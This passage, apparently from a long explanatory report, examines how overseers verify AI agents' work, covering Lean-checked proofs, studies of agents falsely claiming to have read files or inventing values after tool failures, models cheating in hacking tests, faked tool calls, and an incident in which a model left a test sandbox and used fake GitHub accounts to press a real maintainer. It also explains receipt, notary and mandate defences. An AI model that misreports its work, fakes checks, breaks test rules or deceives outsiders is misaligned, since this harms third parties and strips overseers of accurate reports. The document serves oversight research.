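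The model defending the wrong answer could also use verified quotations. Its opponent could respond with a passage that the first model had left out, which the matching software could not do. The improvement therefore came from the debate, and an overseer who reads only one agent's report has no opponent to supply the missing passage.

Later systems still use exact references. Onweller and colleagues mention a feature Anthropic introduced in 2025 that links statements to exact positions in the source documents. Copying text also seems to introduce fewer errors than rewriting it. Hirsch and colleagues examined passages that research systems had copied word for word and found that 3.8% in one system and 6.4% in another were misleading or impossible to understand without their context. For example, a report might quote "the brakes are safe in all weather" from a sentence that begins "The manufacturer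 wrongly claimed that". Those rates are low, but they measure only whether a passage was faithful to its own document, not whether the document was right or whether the agent had ignored others that disagreed.

### What tests and proof checkers certify

When an agent reports that its program passed every test, an overseer can often rerun the tests to check. But tests show only how the program behaved with the inputs used. Suppose an agent writes a function that sorts a company's customers by name but mistakenly deletes one of them when two customers share a name. The function passes every test in which all the names are different, and the company discovers the mistake when a deleted customer stops receiving invoices. If the agent also wrote the tests, it may have forgotten about repeated names in both the function and the tests.

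A mathematical proof can cover every possible case. People and AI models can write proofs in the programming language Lean, where a small program called the kernel checks each step. If the kernel works correctly and accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms. Somebody still has to check that the formal theorem is the one people care about.

The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. Buzzard writes a version in Lean that looks right but allows zero. This version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement but would never accept a proof of it.

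A mistake that makes a theorem easier to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required *a* to be both zero and greater than zero, no numbers would meet the condition, so the theorem would be trivially true and Lean would accept a very short proof.

A formal theorem can be correct without being the main theorem of the paper it accompanies. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large collection of mathematical results, 290 of which came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of these did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper could easily assume that it did.

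Checking the statement can take a lot of work. Axiom Math's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. In November 2026, Buzzard wrote that he had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification.

### How outsiders checked the Riemann hypothesis

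Mathematicians handled these problems well in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture concerns the zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The release consisted of a four-page note and more than 17 million lines of Lean code. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), the note did not contain the proof, so anyone who wanted to judge it had to start with the code.

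Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published the formal statement 16 months earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, as part of their work for Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library. In Mathlib's version, if the zeta function is zero at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is ½. Experts had examined this statement before Alpöge released anything, so he could not have chosen an easier one without others noticing.

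*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how outsiders then checked the proof. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof, a plain data file that could not run hidden instructions. Someone wrote a separate file containing only the official statement, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof. The day after the release, the communities certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

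In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) published the results of his own checks, along with the files and commands needed to repeat them. All 175,187 parts of the code compiled without errors. He also listed the assumptions behind the main theorems and found only Lean's three standard axioms. Lean lets authors leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry", which would have appeared in the list.

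Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so Claude helped with both the proof and this check of it. Others could run the same checks without Claude, so they do not have to trust his results. If they did, Claude's involvement in both would be a serious weakness. His table also avoids the ambiguity of "Found 20 document(s)". Two older checkers could not process one part of the proof, and he recorded them as "declined", with a note that this was not a rejection. Five parts of the code exceeded one checker's default limit on computation steps, and he reported that they passed when he raised the limit.

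Using several checkers addressed a real risk. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) writes that AI agents had become very good at finding bugs in software, including Lean's own kernel. Some people feared that an agent asked for a difficult proof might exploit such a bug instead of finding a valid proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to. Under his supervision, Claude wrote a checker called con-leche and a formal proof that its method cannot accept a false theorem. That proof assumes that standard set theory is consistent. It does not rule out errors in the software that compiles and runs con-leche, so Breitner also produced con-ron, a version in another programming language.

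In *From Proof Construction to Independent Checking*, Molnár (2026) repeated the full procedure on one workstation in less than four hours, after others had shortened the proof to about 113,000 lines. The log shows seven acceptances, but Molnár points out that one checker ran twice and two others were related versions of Lean's own kernel. Con-leche and con-ron also share a design, so the seven passes are closer to four independent ones. That is still strong evidence, because a false proof would have to exploit a different error in each.

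Lean certified the proof before a full explanation that people could read was available, and mathematicians cannot learn from the certification why the hypothesis is true. Alpöge also proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis, but only for one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. He states this limit in his note, and Sutherland and Molnár state it too. Someone who hears only that Lean has verified "the generalized Riemann hypothesis" could easily think the result covers every L-function.

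## How often AI agents misreport their work, and whether they mean to

Dozens of people reran the checks on the Riemann proof, but few overseers rerun an agent's checks on an ordinary task. If a company asks an agent to review its code, somebody reads the agent's final message and perhaps skims the attached report, but doesn't check further. The message may contain an overclaim, which is a statement about the agent's own work that its record of tool calls does not support. In 2026, several research groups examined how often agents misreport their work.

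### Claims to have read unopened files

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave agents five jobs that each involved reading a set of files. The agents had to turn a software team's list of open tasks into a plan, vet mathematical proofs, check a billing service for security problems, review the configuration of computing infrastructure, and decide whether a payments service was ready for release. Nothing prevented them from finishing, since the tools worked and each set of files was small enough for every model to take in at once. The instructions put no pressure on the agents and asked them to explain how they had scoped the review.

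Each of the twelve models attempted every job 20 times, except that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs that involved code. This made 1,140 runs. Software then searched the tool output from each run and counted a file as read if the output contained even one line that appeared in no other file, so an agent got credit for a file after seeing a small part of it. An AI judge compared the agent's final message and report with the list of files counted as read.

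In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. An agent that says so misleads nobody, but only 19.6% of the incomplete reviews came with such an admission. In 52.8% of them the agent claimed to have read everything, and in 27.5% it did not mention the gap. The eight commercial models compared as follows:

| Model | Reviews that left a file unread | Of these, claimed to have read everything | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
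|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |

Which model looks best depends on the measure. Grok 4.6 made the fewest false claims of a complete review, but it didn't mention the gap in two thirds of its incomplete reviews. When Claude Opus 5's review was incomplete, it always either admitted the gap or denied it, and it admitted it more often than any other model.

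The false claims also hid mistakes. Smyth and colleagues had planted one to four defects in each set of files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but their readers knew that some work remained. These percentages combine jobs of different difficulty, which may explain part of the differences.

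The jobs were also deliberately demanding. Simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, and Smyth and colleagues warn against applying their rates to all agent work. They developed the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have put Anthropic's models at a disadvantage.

An agent that claims to have read a file it never opened is presenting a counterfeit check. In about a third of the misleading reports (213 of 622), the agent instead didn't mention the files it hadn't read. This is closer to borrowed legitimacy, because the agent had read some files and let the reader assume it had read the others. Even these reports are mostly omissions rather than palters. But an agent in this study could have paltered quite easily. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent had read less than half of the lines, and it could still have truthfully said that it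 had opened every file.

### Made-up answers after a tool fails

The agents in that study had working tools. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) studied how agents respond when a tool returns nothing usable. An agent might ask a bank's system for an account balance and receive the message "status: ok" with the value "#Zx!!". It should report that the value was unreadable. Sethi and colleagues counted an answer as dishonest if it gave a value, such as $4,182.30, without any warning, or made up an excuse, such as being unable to access account balances.

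The main model tested was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 688 questions about invented companies, patients, flights and so on. With minimal instructions, 10% of its answers were dishonest. The figure was 14% when the instructions told it to base its answer on the value the tool returned, and 25% with the standard instructions of CrewAI, a framework for building agents, though the CrewAI test followed a slightly different procedure. Most of the dishonest answers were made-up or unusable values, and excuses were rare.

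Whether the tool reported its failure affected the rate of dishonest answers much more than the wording of the instructions did. When the tool returned "error", the model never answered dishonestly under the second set of instructions, and did so at most 1.2% of the time under any set. When the tool returned "ok" but the value was missing or useless, the rate under the second set ranged from 3.5% for messages that were cut off to 45.3% for messages in which "REDACTED" replaced the value.

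That last figure probably makes the problem look worse than it is, because Sethi and colleagues also counted an answer as a fabrication if it merely repeated the useless content. A customer who reads that his balance is "[REDACTED]" knows that something has gone wrong. An invented balance is far more harmful, and it is a counterfeit check, since no tool returned the number. The closest case to borrowed legitimacy involved tools that returned outdated or unavailable values. The model answered dishonestly in 18.6% of those cases, presumably sometimes by passing off a real but old value as current.

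Gemini 2.5 Flash is also old and inexpensive by late-2026 standards. Three other models likewise fabricated more often when told to rely on the tool, and the smaller ones had higher rates, so the best current agents may well do better. A larger Gemini model marked the answers, and a person checked only 30 of its marks.

### What users complain about and developers admit

In both of those studies, the researchers set up the task. For *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues instead collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities that discuss AI agents. They used an AI model to pick out 6,623 passages in which users described an agent handling a task in an unexpected way. In 679 of them, or 10.3%, the agent had reported doing something it had not done. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting otherwise. False reporting was the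 fourth most common of 23 kinds of complaint, after running on without making progress, ignoring instructions and departing from the agreed plan.

The 10.3% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often agents misreport. People post about what annoys them and what they happen to notice. When Mittal and colleagues showed descriptions of the 23 failures to 73 experienced users, the failures that most of them had encountered were not the ones people complained about most on Reddit. Smyth and colleagues cite a study of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the misaligned episodes. That figure is also a share of failures, not of sessions.

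Only 52 passages (0.8%) concerned an agent citing a source that did not match its claim, the complaint closest to borrowed legitimacy. But users may never notice such an error, so the small number of complaints is poor evidence that the problem is rare.

Developers also acknowledge misreporting in their system cards, which describe the testing and risks of each new model. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work.

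According to Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, the model also "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A sub-agent is an AI agent that does part of a job and reports back to the main agent. A main agent that relays unverified claims resembles Wirecard's auditor, who relied on a trustee's documents about money in a bank. The agent may describe the sub-agent's report accurately and still be wrong about the work. In an extra 1,200 runs with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required agents to use sub-agents or forbade it. Agents with sub-agents more often read something from every file. But when they left files unread, between 83% and 100% of their reports, depending on the model, hid this.

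### Whether overseers believe claims backed by tools

Most of these misreports, then, are unsupported claims, which comparing the report with the log would expose. An agent could also do what the excavator seller did and mislead its overseer with genuine results. The argument that this is a real danger has four premises: overseers give weight to claims backed by tools, agents choose which tools to run and which results to show, training can reward reports that merely look good, and some agents would knowingly take advantage of this. The first three are enough for agents to mislead by accident, but their reports are deceptions only if the fourth also holds.

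The evidence for the first premise is good when the overseer is an AI model. In Jeffries's study of the Polish archive, AI verifiers accepted all the false answers about totals, coverage and estimates when the wording of the tool output seemed to support them. AI judges that couldn't open any of the citations have also preferred answers with more varied ones.

There is less evidence about human overseers. Users surveyed by Mittal and colleagues thought the most serious failures were also the hardest to notice, and users who had never encountered a particular failure expected it to be harder to spot than users who had. This suggests that people don't know when to be suspicious, but these answers don't measure how much more people believe "all tests passed" when it comes with a test log.

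Some users do not trust their agents at all. One of them, whose word "babysitting" appears in the paper's title, watches most of what his agent does and says this takes several times longer than doing the work himself. A more basic objection is that overseers are right to give weight to tool results, because a program that passes its tests is more likely to work than one that has never run. They are wrong only when they give a pass more weight than the odds rule allows. So the premise holds only for some overseers and some checks.

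### Whether agents control what overseers see

An agent has a lot of freedom in how it does a job, because people describe jobs in a sentence or two. The agents that reviewed files decided for themselves which files to open and what to write about them. Suppose an agent has to show that a program works, but a timing fault makes the program fail nine times out of ten. The agent runs the test ten times, gets a genuine pass on the tenth run, and reports that the program passed, with a link to that run.

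However, the log also contains the other nine runs, so an overseer who reads it, or has software compare it with the report, will find them. Smyth and colleagues measured overclaims in much this way, by comparing the agents' reports with the record of what they had read. An agent is easier to catch in this way than the excavator seller, who leaves no record that would show he does not own the machines.

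This objection works well against an agent that hides results, but not against one that never runs the tests that would produce them. If the agent tests its customer list only with names that differ, the log shows only genuine passes. The overseer has to think of the missing test, which takes more knowledge than comparing two documents. The log also doesn't help when a tool leaves something out, as in the scooter company's search for complaints.

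An overseer must also be able to trust the log. In 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated hacked the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on an evaluation. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis of the incident by the evaluation group METR, which found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. Faked tool calls are counterfeit checks, which signed receipts made outside the model are meant to prevent.

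### Whether training rewards a good-looking report

Developers train agents partly by trial and error. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes behaviour that scored well more likely. If the grader sees only the final report, a false claim to have read every file scores as well as a true one and takes less work. An admission that half the files remain unread may score lower than either.

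Some direct evidence links training to misleading behavior. OpenAI's earlier model o3 made false statements about its own actions, which OpenAI blamed on graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. Smyth and colleagues also cite research in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing evaluators without making them correspondingly more correct. *Machine Bullshit* found that such training made paltering more harmful.

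Still, nobody has shown that this pressure caused the overclaims in the file reviews. Smyth and colleagues say that testing this was beyond the scope of their work, and they offer a second explanation that doesn't depend on a badly designed grader. The training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported. Training would then not have distinguished doing the work from reporting it as done, and a model that had learned only to report it as done would show no problem until it was given a long and tedious task.

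Developers can also train models not to misreport their work. OpenAI gave o3 impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review in 48% of their incomplete reviews, and either claimed it or hid the gap in 94%. This does not prove that the training was useless, because the rates might have been higher without it, and admitting that a task is impossible differs from admitting to stopping halfway through a possible one.

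Smyth and colleagues' results suggest that developers should let graders compare agents' reports with logs. If they did, agents would presumably learn to make fewer claims that the logs contradict. But a report built from well-chosen true results would pass the same comparison, so better grading could conceivably reduce made-up checks and leave selectively reporting genuine ones as the easiest way to look successful. None of the studies described here tested this guess.

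### Whether agents mislead on purpose

Honest error seems to explain some of the misreports. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always reported a failure when the tool signaled one. When Sethi and colleagues added a short instruction to write "OK" or "FAILED" before each answer, depending on whether the tool had returned a usable value, dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. Such a short instruction probably would not have had this effect if the model had been hiding failures deliberately. It seems more likely that the model had not registered the failure, or that its instructions gave it no option except to answer.

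The file reviews are harder to explain as mistakes. Each agent had a record of its tool calls, which showed the files it had opened. Yet agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. Losing track might explain missing a file or two, but not nine tenths of the material. This still does not establish an intention to deceive. A model may end its report with "I reviewed all the files" because reviews usually end that way, without consulting its record. Smyth and colleagues deliberately defined overclaiming so that they did not have to decide whether the agents meant to deceive.

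Breaking an explicit rule is better evidence of a choice. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government. The models had to find a "flag", a hidden piece of data, by hacking into a practice system within set limits. AISI counted it as cheating if they used a shortcut that the rules banned or that lay outside the task. Over 475 runs each, the rates were:

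| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Some models, for instance, searched the web for the answer. This comes closer to borrowed legitimacy than anything in the file reviews. A flag found online matches the stored answer, so the scorer correctly accepts it. The overseer then concludes that the model can break into the system, although finding the flag online doesn't show that. The models also did not mention what they had done, and when asked afterwards, they called it wrong less than half the time.

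But the models may have cheated only to reach the flag, without considering what an overseer would conclude from it. And a model that denies having done wrong may have misunderstood the rules, which are easy to misjudge in a test that requires breaking into systems.

### The fake accounts in the British test

The clearest case of deliberate deception by an agent also comes from AISI. In July 2026, it was testing Claude Mythos 5, an invitation-only Anthropic model, on a similar task. AISI deliberately runs such tests under permissive conditions, with internet access and some safety filters off, according to its *Incident Report*. The model left the practice system and submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub. It created several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted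 real developers in UK cyber test*, and AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

The model that submitted the code had also created all the accounts that supported it. They were real GitHub accounts for invented people. GitHub does not certify that two accounts belong to two people, so the maintainer could learn from the platform only that several accounts supported the code. An agent that does this has at least made it appear that there is independent support for someone else to rely on.

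*An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 test runs. Anthropic considered the behaviour severe, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026). The company's system card for the model had described its behaviour in tests as roughly comparable to that of the earlier Claude Opus 4.8.

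The model's reasoning makes its intentions difficult to judge, because it called the people it was attacking "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated whether this was an honest mistake. They went back to the point just before the model submitted the malicious code, edited the summary of earlier work it was relying on, and let it continue in a simulation with no internet access.

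The edits inserted as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four of them, the model, when asked separately, said more often than not that an attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. When it carried on with the task instead, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

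The model's arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often bad. For example, it inferred that an AI agent was running the project because the project contained a file of instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant. A human programmer who uses the assistant would have the same file, so by the odds rule the file should hardly have changed the model's belief. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid reason, and every one that they observed favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

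That puts the conduct somewhere between error and intent. The model knowingly created false identities and planned how to disguise the malicious code. But it may not have been hiding a belief that its victims were real, because it may have talked itself out of that belief or never considered it. In the simulated reruns, the models that attacked mentioned possible harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of cases. An overseer reading an agent's written reasoning would have trouble catching this, because a false justification that the agent accepts looks the same as an honest one. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring software would probably have missed a similar incident of its own for this reason.

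The behaviour also appeared in 100 simulated scenarios that AISI built, in which a model had a hacking task and could attack an outsider to complete it. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Opus 4.8 often ran out of room for its work, so its rate might otherwise have been higher. Newer Anthropic models tried this in at most 1% of runs, but they also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, which may explain the low rate. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might have attacked less often if it had thought they were real.

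The incident is strong evidence that a capable agent will sometimes use false signs of support to get what its task seems to require, but weak evidence that agents mislead their own overseers with true results. Mythos 5 deceived a stranger to complete the task its overseers had set, mostly by using invented people. The Record reported that AISI said the incident "should be interpreted with caution and nuance", and hacking exercises without safety filters are unlike the work that most agents do.

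### An experiment that could separate error from intent

The studies of misreporting did not vary what the agent stood to gain or whether anyone would catch it. An experiment on selective reporting could vary both. Researchers could give agents true test results, some good and some bad for the program each agent had written, and ask each for a report. They would tell half the agents that the overseer will see the full log, and the other half that the overseer will see only the report.

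If the agents left out bad results equally often whether or not anyone would see the log, habit or carelessness would be enough to explain it. If they left out as many good results as bad ones, there would be no reason to suspect bias. But if they left out bad results mainly when nobody would see the log, it would be difficult to call that an accident. None of the studies described here made this comparison. They show that agents often misreport their work and sometimes break rules to finish it, but not whether any agent selects true results in order to mislead the people it works for.

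## Checks that the overseer runs and what they still miss

An overseer can check an agent's work without knowing whether the agent would mislead her on purpose. She can demand evidence that the agent could not have made up, or repeat part of the work herself. Each defence lets her answer only some of the five questions from the excavator example: what the checker tested, who wrote the content, which subject the checker tested, who carried the request and the answer, and what the relying party concluded.

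### Receipts for tool calls

An agent's runtime is the ordinary software that carries out the AI model's tool calls. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system called NabaOS in which the runtime also signs a receipt for every call. It works in six steps:

1. A user asks the agent to look for emails from Alice.
2. The runtime searches the mailbox and writes a receipt. This contains the tool's name, the time, the number of results, a few facts such as the sender's name, and hashes (digital fingerprints) of the query and the output. The runtime signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees.
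3. The runtime gives the model the output and the receipt's number.
4. The model writes its answer and labels each claim as a direct reading of the output, an inference, a comparison, a statement from an outside source, a report that nothing turned up, or unsupported.
5. Verification software looks up the receipt for each claim, checks the signature and compares the claim with the record.
6. The user sees the answer with ratings that show how far to trust it.

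If the model writes that Alice sent five emails but the receipt records three, the software flags the claim. For an inference such as "Alice seems stressed", the software confirms only that emails from Alice exist. It accepts "no emails found" if the search returned nothing.

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 constructed answers in four languages, 1,200 of which contained a planted falsehood. It caught 91% of the falsehoods, raised false alarms on 4% of the clean answers and added about 12 milliseconds per answer. A simpler method, asking the model the same question twice and comparing the answers, caught 45% and took three to five seconds. NabaOS did best on invented tool calls (94%) and worst on invented sources (78%). The six kinds of falsehood were equally common and their detection rates average 87%, so the overall figure of 91% looks slightly too high. Basu acknowledges that natural falsehoods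 may differ from planted ones.

The labels are a weak point, because a dishonest model could label a guess as a direct reading. But the software can catch an invented call or a wrong count without relying on the labels.

Developers should not copy the paper's signature formula as printed. Basu says the signature protects the number of results, but the formula leaves out both that number and the extracted facts. Someone with access to the stored receipts could change the recorded number of results from 3 to 5, and the signature would still be valid. The hash of the output would expose the change only if somebody had kept the output and counted the results again.

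Receipts work well against counterfeit checks, since an agent that invents a tool call has no receipt for it. They also expose some selective reporting, because the runtime issues a receipt for every call, including failed test runs that the agent leaves out of its report.

But a receipt shows only that the agent made a call, which may have been the wrong one. Suppose the scooter company's agent searches for "K4 brake failure", and the only relevant customer wrote that her K4 "wouldn't stop". The search returns nothing, the receipt correctly records zero results, and the software accepts the claim that no customer has reported brake failure. Clearer tool output, like the repaired wording in the archive study, could include a warning that the search matched only those exact words. The overseer could also spot the problem by reading the query, if she has the query itself and not just its hash.

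In Basu's test, 98.7% of the claims with the top rating were correct, and most of the errors came from tools that had returned wrong data. But the tools were simulated. A company whose real search tool stops at 100 results without warning should expect more errors.

### The case against zero-knowledge proofs

The title of Basu's paper refers to a rival approach, the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Fiat and Shamir's card, for example, proves that it holds a secret number without disclosing it. Researchers have built similar proofs that a particular AI model produced a particular answer.

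Basu raises three objections to such a proof. It takes minutes per question, which is far too slow for an assistant that should reply within a second. It typically needs specialised graphics hardware. It is also still valid when a model runs exactly as designed but produces a false answer.

Better methods may remove the first two objections but not the third, which is about what the proofs test. The proofs are still useful against a different deception, in which a company charges for an expensive model and secretly uses a cheap one. NabaOS receipts would not reveal that, and Basu accepts that a developer could combine the proofs with the receipts.

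### Receipts signed by the service

Runtime receipts are only as trustworthy as whoever controls the runtime. A company that rents an agent may let the supplier control the runtime, in which case the supplier holds the key and can sign false receipts. The overseer would then be in much the same position as Peregrine's auditor, who wrote to an address that the suspect had chosen.

In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) therefore proposes that the service receiving the call sign a record of it instead. When an agent queries a database, the database company signs a record of the call with its own key, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The owner later collects the records and compares them with the agent's report. Neither the agent nor its supplier can forge the records without the database company's key. The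 extra work takes the service about half a millisecond of computing time per call.

This still leaves ways to hide things. If an agent never calls the complaints database, the log contains no receipt, and the owner cannot tell whether the agent did nothing or worked somewhere else. The log's operator could return only ten of twenty receipts, and all ten would pass verification. A service could sign false receipts to help the supplier. The more immediate problem is that services have little reason to issue receipts at all, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

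### Proofs that data came from a website

Suppose an agent reports a share price and attaches a saved copy of the stock exchange's web page. The copy proves little, because anyone can edit it. The encrypted connection doesn't help either, because both ends of an https session share the same secret keys. The agent could encrypt a false page and claim that the exchange had sent it.

TLSNotary prevents this by adding a third party, the notary. The agent and the notary act together as the browser. Neither can complete the connection alone, and only the agent can read the page. Afterwards the notary signs a sealed fingerprint of the exchange, which the agent cannot change. The agent shows the page to the overseer, who checks it against the notary's signature and the website's certificate. *VET Your Agent* (2025) applies such proofs to AI agents. Unlike Figuera's receipts, these proofs do not need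 the website's cooperation.

The overseer has to trust the notary completely, as *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (2024) warns. A dishonest notary could help the agent forge proof that a website sent a page it never sent. The overseer can avoid this by acting as the notary herself, but then her computer has to take part in every connection.

Web proofs would have made it harder for Peregrine's owner to deceive regulators with forged printouts of online bank statements. But they prove only where data came from. A proof that a page came from fincen.gov shows that FinCEN's website displayed an entry, and the entry is whatever the applicant typed. A fake shop can have a valid certificate too, so an agent can prove just as reliably that the shop's website promises delivery within two days.

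The agent can also choose which parts of the page to reveal. This protects passwords and private data, but it also makes it just as easy to palter. If a safety report says "no defects found in the two scooters we tested", an agent could reveal only "no defects found", and both the signature and the words would be genuine. The overseer should therefore ask for the whole page, apart from any private fields she has agreed to leave out.

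### Signed payment authorisations

When an agent spends money, the seller and the bank need to know that its user agreed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records this agreement in signed files called mandates. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two kinds. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the seller. The payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the means of payment, and goes to the payment companies.

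If the user is present, the seller signs the final order and the agent passes it to a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software rather than an AI model. The user reads the order there and approves it, for example with a fingerprint. The separate screen is meant to stop the agent from showing the user a different order from the one being approved. Alice's card needed its own screen in the mafia's restaurant for the same reason.

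If the user will be away, she signs limits in advance. An example in the documentation allows one pair of gold trainers, from one named shop, for at most $200, within an hour. The agent then signs an order for $199 with its own key, and the companies that receive the mandates check the order against the limits.

A valid mandate is good evidence that the user approved certain terms and that the purchase stayed within them. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind FIDO2 security keys, calls mandates a durable record of consent. In a dispute, they can show whether the agent exceeded its instructions. AP2 also lets the agent's provider sign for the user, but this is weaker evidence because the shop has to take the provider's word that she agreed. The agent also drafts the terms that the user approves, so she may accept an unfamiliar shop just because the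 agent listed it.

The mandate proves very little about the seller. The seller's signature shows only that whoever holds a certain key offered the trainers for $199. A fake shop can sign that offer and send nothing, just as it can accept a real card payment and send nothing.

The way AP2 divides the checking doesn't protect against a dishonest seller. The payment companies check the amount and the payee, but for privacy they normally receive only a hash of the order. The seller checks that the goods match what the user allowed. This would catch an agent's mistake if the seller is honest, but a dishonest seller could approve goods that don't match.

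AP2's designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or message take over an agent. They therefore treat every agent as a potential attacker. If hidden instructions lead the agent to choose a bad product, the user can still lose money, but the mandate limits the loss to the amount she allowed, here $200. She can reduce the risk by allowing only certain shops, but only if she already knows which ones are honest.

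Few shops use these mandates yet. *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* (PYMNTS) reports that Google donated AP2 to the alliance in April 2026 and that Mastercard donated a related framework. A working group there is to develop both further. *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) reports that only 26 sites had adopted UCP, Google's broader shopping protocol, by September. The number using AP2 may differ, because UCP makes AP2 support optional. In August, the consultancy Flagship Advisory Partners looked at 80 companies and found four that supported checkout by agents, all of them American. One of the four, the business software company Salesforce, supports AP2.

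The standards are also still competing. *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, is developing its own way to record what a consumer authorised. It also reports a survey in which 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products but only 37% would let it authorise payments, which may matter more for adoption. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reports that those three companies are trying to make agent payment protocols work together.

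### Rechecking a random sample

Receipts, web proofs and mandates give the overseer somebody else's record. She can also repeat some of the agent's checks herself. Basu proposes this for agents whose tool calls are not visible to the runtime. Software reopens the cited web addresses, reruns calculations and checks important facts against a second source, which adds 200 to 500 milliseconds. A person who has to read and judge each source needs minutes, so she may have time to check only a sample.

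Suppose she rechecks each claim with probability *p*, deciding separately for each one. Any particular false claim escapes with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* false claims all escape with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. Her chance of catching at least one is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Chance of rechecking each claim | 1 false claim | 5 false claims | 20 false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% |
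| 30% | 30% | 83% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% | over 99.9% |

Suppose an agent reviews 200 contracts and reports that none contains a penalty clause. The overseer can treat this as 200 claims, one for each contract, and reread each contract with a probability of 10%, or about 20 contracts in total. If 20 of the 200 do contain the clause, she has an 88% chance of finding at least one mistake. A single mistake is reason enough to reject the report and have somebody read the rest. But if only one contract contains the clause, her chance of finding it is 10%.

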